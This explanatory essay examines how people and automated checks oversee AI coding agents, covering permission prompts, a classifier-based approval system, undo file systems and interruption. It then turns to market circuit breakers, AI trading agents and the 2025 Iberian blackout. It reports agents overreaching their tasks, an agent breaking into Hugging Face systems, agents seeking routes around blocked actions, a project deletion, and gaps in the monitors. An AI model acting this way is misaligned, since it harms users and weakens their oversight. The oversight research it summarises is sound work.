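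That decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who had barely started still let about 83 per cent through, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Yan's results also suggest that fatigue played a small part, since participants spent only about two minutes in all on their decisions, and those who saw ten prompts approved a slightly larger share of the overreach than those who saw 18. Anthropic's testers would probably have been more careful if their own code had been at risk.

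Some permission prompts omit information the user needs. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. People rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so these reports show how damage happens but not how often.

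Clearer prompts would help in such cases, but the prompts in Yan's study were already clear. "Read your private messages" needs no technical knowledge to understand, and 12 of the 34 people who were asked about every action allowed it. Some of them may have been happy to, since the study counts any action the task did not call for as overreach. Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants whether an assistant should take such actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never", later chose "ask" for that category, and then saw the request. They approved 24 of these requests, against their own earlier answers.

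Approving without much thought can also be sensible. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. A user who reads them all properly spends about five and a half hours for each harmful request. That is well worth doing to prevent a wiped drive, but not to prevent damage to a file that takes a minute to restore.

Programmers say they divide their attention in roughly this way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about permissions and then surveyed 107. About 77 per cent of those surveyed said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider powers more carefully. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read things than change them, and 82 per cent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. These are good reasons to check less carefully, but a third also said they had simply become less careful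 over time. Almost half said they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers, unless people who answer such surveys are unusually careful or overestimate their own care.

The explanations call for different remedies. Showing fewer prompts helps tired users, while listing the files a command will change helps users who cannot interpret the command. Neither helps much when a user with good reason to trust the agent receives a rare dangerous request. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because it may treat a habit of clicking "allow" as a considered preference.

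### When software gives the answer

Anthropic responded to these figures by having software make most of the decisions, and made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions go to a separate AI model, which receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass is set to block too much rather than too little, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. If the model blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions again.

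The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89 per cent. The testers had caught six of the 116 that it let through, so having a person like them review those commands would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Its earlier, harder test used 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of these, and it also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

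This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that people cannot be removed from these decisions because instructions are often too vague to show what the user would allow. A better model may recognise more dangers, but it has no access to a preference that the user never expressed. However, asking the user does not always prevent overreach. In Yan's study, the sorting model referred every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped every overreach, but it would also have left the traveller without a ride to the airport.

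### Stepping in while the agent works

The composite miners did not need permission for each task, because they could see the state of the coal face and adjust. Similarly, a user can let an agent run, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people move towards this way of working as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped.

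Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. This is plausible because someone who approves every step can object when asked and has less need to interrupt. However, an agent that never waits for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives people more to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

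In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical information or correct it (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So people do use interruptions to keep the work on course, but the figures do not show how often an interruption prevented serious damage.

An agent can act too quickly for a user to interrupt it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and deleting a folder can take a fraction of a second. A permission prompt holds the action until the user answers, whereas an interruption stops only what has not yet happened. Interruption therefore suits mistakes that build up gradually, such as when an agent misunderstands a design and spends ten minutes writing the wrong program.

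Interrupting an agent also requires someone to watch it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40 per cent said they sometimes let them run with little monitoring, and 42 per cent said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of fatigue, lack of time or too much information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's point about automation also holds for agents, because long use wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise them. Supervision also depends on people acting on the problems they notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI recorded warning signs weeks before its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, but did not act on them.

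The agent can also consult the user on its own initiative. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, while only 11 per cent sought approval for an action. A choice between approaches gives the user something to think about, which a request to run the next command rarely does. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and an agent has no reason to ask about an unwanted purchase that it mistakes for a helpful one.

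### Undo, limited permissions and approval of plans

Zhong and colleagues collected damaging incidents and demonstrated attacks, and 40 per cent of those with a known outcome led to losses that the user could not fully recover. They built a file system, YoloFS, to make such losses rarer. It holds every change in a separate area, so the original files stay intact until the user accepts the result. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. YoloFS also attaches permissions to files and folders instead of the wording of commands, so the same permissions apply whether the agent deletes a file with the delete command or with Python.

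YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command also caused hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, but the user still had to decide whether to keep the changes. On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS also reduced prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and almost every task was completed with or without it.

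Undo doesn't help anyone notice a mistake sooner, but it gives a supervisor more time to catch one while it can still be reversed. Slow supervision therefore does less harm. Undo also replaces many decisions about what commands might do with one decision about what they did. But that final review could become a formality too. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a tired user facing hundreds of changed files may accept them all, as many people do with prompts.

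Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger. Leaked secrets made up 17 per cent of the harm in the collected incidents and attacks. Limits work better here, because an agent without access to a password cannot leak it. Irreversible actions may also be rare enough for people to consider each one. When Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, so a user asked about only those would see about eight prompts per thousand actions. They are hard to identify beforehand, however, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

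Tight limits can also backfire. Zhong and colleagues found that isolated environments sometimes stopped agents from running tests or building programs, and that repeated requests to lift the restrictions led users to switch them off. One person disabled the delete protection in Cursor, another programming agent, so that it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

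Users can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of proposed plans but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. People evidently examine plans more critically, perhaps because a plan concerns the goal they care about and they see it before any work has begun. But a rejected plan may have been clumsy rather than harmful, so the figures do not show that reviewing plans prevents more harm than reviewing single actions.

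A plan also protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. A harness could enforce the approved plan by turning it into permissions. A plan for Yan's simulated day would have included the airport ride and the message to the roommate but no bank records, so the harness could have refused access to bank records without asking the user. Agents often discover what they need only as they work, so some prompts would remain. But these would appear only when the agent requested something outside the plan, so the user would have more reason to read them than repeated prompts for routine commands.

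## China's stock-market trading halts of January 2016

When a user refuses an AI agent one command, the agent may look for another way to finish its task. Investors who know what will trigger a control can adapt even before it takes effect. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops all share trading after a large price move. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) hoped it would calm the market after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 45 per cent between June and August 2015. The CSRC suspended the rule after four trading days.

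### Closed before ten in the morning

Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 rose or fell 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times at which the index crossed these thresholds.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
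|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 pm | 9:42 am |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 pm | 9:57 am |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 pm | 9:58 am |
| Minutes of trading that day, out of 240 | about 138 | about 13 |

The exchanges announced that Thursday that they would suspend the rule from the next day. A CSRC spokesman, Deng Ge, said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts and investors complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together.

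The exchanges knew the index at every moment, and their computers stopped trading as soon as it reached a threshold, so neither poor information nor delay can explain this failure. But investors also knew the index and the thresholds. When trading resumed after the first halt, they could work out that a further fall of about 2 per cent would prevent them from selling until the next day.

### Why investors sell before a halt

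Traders had long suspected that prices fall faster as they approach such a threshold, a pattern they called the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which this happens even though the market otherwise works perfectly.

The model has two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. If prices fall, the optimists sell some shares to keep their debts under control. As long as they can do this at any moment, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth.

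Optimists cannot sell once the market closes, so those who hold shares with borrowed money could lose more than they own. They therefore have to pay off their debts before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists. The pessimists will buy only at a price they consider fair, so the price at the moment of closure depends entirely on their opinion, however little money they have.

Suppose optimists value the shares at 100 and own 90 per cent of the wealth, while pessimists value them at 90 and own the rest. The price is normally about 99, but it must fall to 90 if the market closes. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the normal price would be about 95 and would fall by only about 5. This is why an early version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that the circuit breaker adds most to volatility when pessimists are a small minority.

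The optimists know that this could happen and start selling before the index reaches the threshold. Their sales lower the price, which makes a closure more likely and gives them a reason to sell more. Suppose a share is worth three points less to someone who is locked in, and the market price falls by three points times the chance of a closure. Bad news alone would have taken the market down 4 per cent, but a 10 per cent chance of closure takes it down 4.3 per cent. Then more bad news arrives, worth another point, and the chance of closure rises to 50 per cent. The market is now down 6.5 per cent, so one point of bad news has lowered prices by 2.2 points and brought the index close to the 7 per cent threshold.

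In the model, the circuit breaker makes the most extreme daily price ranges rarer, as intended, partly because it ends trading. But it also makes prices more volatile on a typical day and lowers them even when they are some way from the threshold.

The pressure to sell early also depends on how long a halt lasts. If share prices move at random, the size of a typical change grows with the square root of time. A market that typically moves 2 per cent over a 240-minute trading day will move about 0.5 per cent in 15 minutes and 0.04 per cent in five seconds. Investors locked in for a whole day under China's rule therefore faced a typical price change about four times as large as in a 15-minute halt, before counting overnight news.

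Whether a halt leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. Some sell because they cannot afford further losses, and a halt stops them from passing the risk to someone else. Others bet on mistaken beliefs, and a halt can keep them from harming themselves. Chen and colleagues find that the overall effect can be positive if enough trading is based on mistaken beliefs.

A halt may also give people time to learn what is going on. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested this in a laboratory market where participants feared being unable to sell later and received news about the true state of the market over time. Halts could make participants better off when this news was reliable, but could distort their trading when it was not.

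### Did the magnet effect happen in China?

Xiang and Lu (2023) looked for a magnet effect in more than 30 million observations of trading in individual companies' shares, in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*. Prices were more likely to keep falling as the index approached a threshold. The effect was larger before the 7 per cent threshold than before the 5 per cent one, as would be expected if traders wanted to avoid being locked in for longer. It was also larger for risky shares and hard-to-sell shares.

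The 30 million observations concern only four halts on two days, so they are weaker evidence than their number might make them seem. Anything else that frightened investors on those days affected thousands of shares at once. The bad news included, on the Monday, a survey showing weak Chinese factory activity and, on the Thursday, a lower official exchange rate for the yuan. Xiang and Lu allowed for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling, which removes part of this problem but probably not all of it.

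Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of futures contracts whose value follows a share index. They found that sudden large jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price change would be a fall did not increase. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of offers to take the other side did not. They also examined a period without circuit breakers in which the index moved enough to have triggered a halt under the rule. In that period, jumps did not become more likely near the threshold.

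Other researchers studied the index's movements in every trading minute of 2015 and found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. After a 5 per cent move, the index was no more likely than usual to continue towards 7 per cent. They concluded that China still needed a circuit breaker. But China had no market-wide circuit breaker in 2015, so investors had no reason to rush to trade before a closure. If anything, the result supports the case against the rule, because it suggests that falls of 5 per cent did not usually continue to 7 per cent without a circuit breaker.

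The United States provides some further evidence. On 27 October 1997, a fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading in New York for 30 minutes. Only 24 minutes after trading resumed, the index reached a second threshold that closed the market for the day. The US authorities later widened the thresholds. Falls of 7 and 13 per cent now each stop trading for 15 minutes, and only a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. After the first halt, the market must therefore fall another six percentage points to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

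Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Hui Chen and his co-authors tested their model on American futures trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer it came. The market halted four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but never fell by as much as 13 per cent on any of those days. Chen saw no obvious sign that trading had broken down before the halts, and thinks the market would probably have managed without them.

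Together, these findings make it likely that China's rule sped up the falls, especially the one-minute fall on 7 January. They do not show that it caused the whole slump, and Deng may have been right that it did not.

### When a measure becomes a trigger

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when an authority starts to rely on it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. In 2015, a 5 per cent fall in the index was a reasonable sign that Chinese investors were worried about the companies. In January 2016, investors also had to worry about being unable to sell as the index neared the threshold for a trading halt, so the same fall was a less reliable sign of worry about the companies. People can also manipulate the measure itself. If an authority inspects every company that reports ten accidents, a company with ten accidents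 has a reason to report nine.

Robert Lucas, another economist, explained in 1976 why forecasts of a policy's effects often go wrong in this way. People choose what to do partly by considering the rules they expect to face, so data from before a rule change may be a poor guide to behaviour after it. China's exchanges designed and tested the circuit breaker on data from 2015, which left them open to this "Lucas critique". Chen and colleagues warn that such data can make halts look much rarer than they will be, and that an authority may therefore set the thresholds too tightly.

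The same problem limits the theory of regulators. Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes that the states of a system occur with fixed frequencies, whatever rule the regulator follows. That is a safe assumption for a thermostat, because the weather does not depend on how the thermostat controls the boiler. But how often a market falls 7 per cent can depend on what the exchange has promised to do when it does.

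An authority could try to avoid this by keeping its threshold secret. Investors could no longer race to sell before a known point, but they might fear a closure on any bad day, and they could not check whether officials were treating everyone alike. It may be better to design the halt so that investors do not need to sell before it happens.

### A five-second pause in Chicago

A much shorter halt seems to have worked in the United States during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

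Share prices had already fallen because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

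The program's rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 4,500, even if most of the 50,000 were the same contracts being resold.

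The E-mini's price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes and then by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, the exchange designed the pause to stop a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. More buyers appeared and selling pressure eased somewhat. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

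One recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it, but the timing is striking and the explanation is plausible. The E-mini had a temporary shortage of buyers, and five seconds gave computers and cross-market traders time to notice the low price. Traders also had no good reason to sell before the pause, since being locked in for five seconds does them little harm. The pause might have helped less if investors had been reacting to major news. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short in that case, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

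Other automatic pauses on the same afternoon made matters worse. Many firms that normally bought and sold individual shares had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for errors. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but many firms stopped at about the same time, and some shares were left with almost no buyers just as the E-mini was recovering. Investors who had ordered a sale at any available price sold shares for as little as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities because the prices were at least 60 per cent away from those shortly before. The exchange in Chicago had stopped and restarted everyone in one market together, whereas these firms left and returned separately.

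### Price bands, market makers and auctions

A price band is a gentler alternative to closing a market. It bars trades above or below certain prices but lets trading continue between them. Soon after the flash crash, the SEC began working with exchanges to limit how far a single share could move before trading in it paused. The American system that followed sets bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The bands move with the price, so a share that falls gradually can fall a long way in a day without reaching a limit. China's thresholds, by contrast, were measured from the previous day's close.

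*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which someone places a mass of mistaken orders. In the simulation, both price bands and halts could prevent large price swings. A halt does this by letting time pass, so that fewer mistaken orders and stop-loss orders reach the market. But bands may also have a magnet effect, pulling the price toward the edge of the band, because investors may fear being unable to sell once the price gets there. Jian and colleagues' review of earlier studies found mixed evidence, mostly from limits on single shares.

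Another approach is to keep buyers in the market. Market makers are firms that offer to both buy and sell a share and profit from the gap between the two prices. Some were already required in 2010 to make these offers continuously, but they could comply with "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000 that they never expected anyone to accept. Stub quotes explain the absurd prices of the flash crash. US authorities later required market makers to keep their offers within a set distance of the current price.

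Market makers need an incentive to fulfil such a duty. Suppose a market maker earns $10,000 on each of 250 calm days a year and would lose $1 million by trading on one terrible day. It would accept a duty to trade every day, because it would still expect to make $1.5 million a year. But when the terrible day comes, it can save $1 million by withdrawing, so the penalty for withdrawing has to exceed $1 million. A larger penalty may drive firms out of the business if they expect terrible days to be common, and no penalty will make a firm buy once it has run out of money.

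Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps ten times a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived during each interval and execute the matching ones at a single price. Being a thousandth of a second faster than rivals would then usually gain a trader nothing, so firms would compete on price instead of speed.

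Batch auctions would make a brief pause part of every trade. The pause would not depend on a fall in prices, so there would be no threshold that made investors rush to sell before prices reached it. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until 2020, which shows that a large market can work this way. However, the price would still fall if everyone decided to sell in the same tenth of a second, because an auction cannot create buyers and a tenth of a second is too short for a pension fund manager to decide to buy.

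### Traders that use similar AI models

The authorities have become more worried about AI in markets over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns that month about agents at different institutions responding to the same information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

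These are warnings about what could happen. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Researchers have started to test how alike AI traders are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading situations. They set aside the part of each model's choices that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and measured how far the remaining parts moved together. If N traders each have remaining variance σ² (a measure of how widely their choices scatter) and an average correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average choice is

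(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent mistakes cancel out, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With these values, the variance for a thousand traders would still be about 0.010, nearly half that of a single trader. If their mistakes were independent, it would be only 0.00002.

More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. If this is generally true, requiring banks to use different AI suppliers may help less than it seems. But the seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

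Similarity among traders is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then the researchers gave every AI trader the same eight false comments, which agreed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so some may have been following instructions. The simulation had no human traders for comparison, and people might also have believed the comments.

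In another experiment, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory test of herding, in which each trader has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that language models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. This does not contradict the previous experiment, because the test measured only whether traders copied one another. Two AI traders that never see each other's decisions can still sell at the same moment because they interpret the same news in the same way. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

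Barr also warned that AI agents could withdraw deposits faster than banks can respond. Bank runs resemble the magnet effect, because depositors who expect a bank to stop paying have a reason to withdraw their money first. An agent that checks the news every second could withdraw its owner's money long before the owner had heard of any trouble.

Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything financial agents do. The Bank of England is working with other institutions on simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding. She suggested that this work could also explore safeguards similar to circuit breakers, or "kill switches" that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. China's experience is a reason to choose the triggers for such safeguards carefully. An AI trader could act on a published threshold as well as any human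 investor and could start selling sooner. Hui Chen recommends looking for direct evidence that trading has broken down instead of relying on prices alone. The near-disappearance of buyers from the E-mini during the flash crash was such evidence.

To detect many AI agents making the same mistake, an authority would also need to compare what they do at different firms. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. Almost all the records came from inside a single firm's system or from a simulation.

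## The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within about 90 seconds. Power plants protected themselves by disconnecting from the grid, which made things worse for the plants still connected. Trading firms had done much the same in the flash crash by leaving the market. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

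Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's high-voltage grid, was measuring voltages and power flows across the country throughout. According to Digital Substation, grid operators' calculations that morning had shown that the system could survive the loss of any single component. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate, led by two from countries the blackout had not reached. According to ENTSO-E, their final report in March 2026 attributed the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single failure.

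### Voltage and reactive power

A grid's frequency and voltage both have to stay within bounds. Frequency, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe, falls when plants generate less power than customers use. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, can be too high in one region while it is normal in another.

As alternating current repeatedly changes direction, some energy flows into the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment and back out again. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in Mvar. It does no useful work, but it affects the voltage, which rises where equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment absorbs.

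A power line does both. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current I:

net reactive power produced = bV² − xI²

Here b and x are constants that depend on the line. Suppose a busy line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 40, so it adds 20 to the grid. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 10 and adds 50. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that this is expected on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and the main lines carry less.

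Operators can lower the voltage by switching on shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Power plants can also absorb it while they stay connected. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they were built, so the highest permitted voltage was at most 5 kV below the level at which they could disconnect.

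### Half an hour of corrections

At 12:03 the voltage began to swing up and down about every 1.6 seconds. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz, in south-west Spain. At 12:19 a slower swing began, repeating about every five seconds. This was a known pattern in which the western and eastern ends of the European grid swing in the opposite direction to its centre.

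Such swings can grow until they break up a grid, so the Spanish and French operators followed a procedure they had agreed in advance. They reduced Spain's exports and fixed the flow on a direct-current link to France, while Red Eléctrica connected spare lines. Both swings died away within five minutes. But Spain now had more lines carrying less current, which raised the voltage. Lower exports also required less generation, and the cheapest offers to reduce it came mostly from solar plants in the south, which then absorbed less reactive power.

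The swings had at times pulled the voltage too low, so operators switched off eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. When the voltage recovered and kept rising, they switched five on between 12:26 and 12:28, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). They also looked for another plant in the south that could control voltage. The quickest available, a gas plant, needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00.

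ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine give the rest of the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across Spain. Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW) within the minute |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants generating 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants generating 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
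| 12:33:17 | Plants generating 928 MW start to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France fails and the grid collapses |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar. When they disconnected, the voltage at their substation rose from about 418 to 424 kV. Each later disconnection also raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect.

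A simple sum shows why such a chain can suddenly become unstoppable. Suppose that every 100 MW of lost generation raises the voltage enough to disconnect another 100a MW. The total loss is then

100 + 100a + 100a² + … = 100/(1 − a)

as long as a is below 1. If a is 0.5, the losses add up to 200 MW, and if a is 0.9 they add up to 1,000. If a is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the chain stops only when no plants are left. Real plants do not disconnect in such regular proportions, but a grid whose voltage is already near the plants' limits has a higher a.

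Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence against collapse, which cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed, but the Government of Spain thinks it probably pushed the voltage still higher, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines.

All this happened too quickly to meet the official definition of a voltage violation. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). ENTSO-E's incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

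### What failed in the feedback loop

Red Eléctrica could see the voltage rising, but not everything causing it. Nobody had live data on solar installations below 1 MW, most of them on rooftops. When some of these switched off, operators saw only that towns seemed to be using more electricity. They also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what plants were supplying, according to pv magazine.

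Staff had to decide whether to switch each reactor and then do it by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Reactors also allow only coarse control, because each is either on or off.

Renewable plants could have adjusted their reactive power continuously, but they ran at a fixed "power factor", which keeps reactive power proportional to output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 Mvar of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar if it cut its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. In voltage-control mode, which is a form of continuous interaction, the same plant would measure the voltage where it joins the grid and absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

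Large conventional plants were required to respond to voltage, but several absorbed too little reactive power. The Government of Spain found that some produced reactive power while the voltage was high, and that the reactive power of one plant in the south had no visible relation to the voltage. Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on these plants, but it had also decided how many of them to run. Only 11 nuclear, coal and gas plants were connected at 12:30, fewer than on any other day that year.

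The protection system failed last. Its relays disconnect a plant when they measure a dangerous voltage, to protect the plant's equipment. Many relays were set to disconnect at voltages below the required levels, and some acted immediately when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Near Granada, the voltage on the main grid was within limits, but the relay was on the other side of a transformer, where it measured a higher voltage. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier.

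Relays, like plants in voltage-control mode, respond locally and automatically. Local responses stabilise a grid only if they push voltage back towards its target, and the relays' responses pushed it further away. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with Europe's.

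### What plants had reason to do

Conventional plants that Red Eléctrica called on to control voltage were paid at least enough to cover their costs. Their reactive power had to match a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, but ENTSO-E found that they lost no money if they missed this target. The rules also set no standard for how quickly the plants should respond. In several cases the plants seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings, as one would expect if nobody paid for better ones.

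Most renewable plants had been technically able to control voltage for years, but the Government of Spain says that the rules neither required nor allowed them to. Red Eléctrica had proposed a new rule and was still waiting for approval when the blackout happened. It had also been waiting since 2021 for approval of an update to the voltages that plants had to withstand.

Market prices encouraged sudden changes in output. Between 10:30 and 11:15 that morning, the price of electricity was about minus €10 per megawatt-hour, so a 100 MW solar plant would have paid roughly €1,000 an hour to keep running. Solar output dropped sharply, and the voltage rose. The plants' owners responded sensibly to the price, which did not include the effect on voltage.

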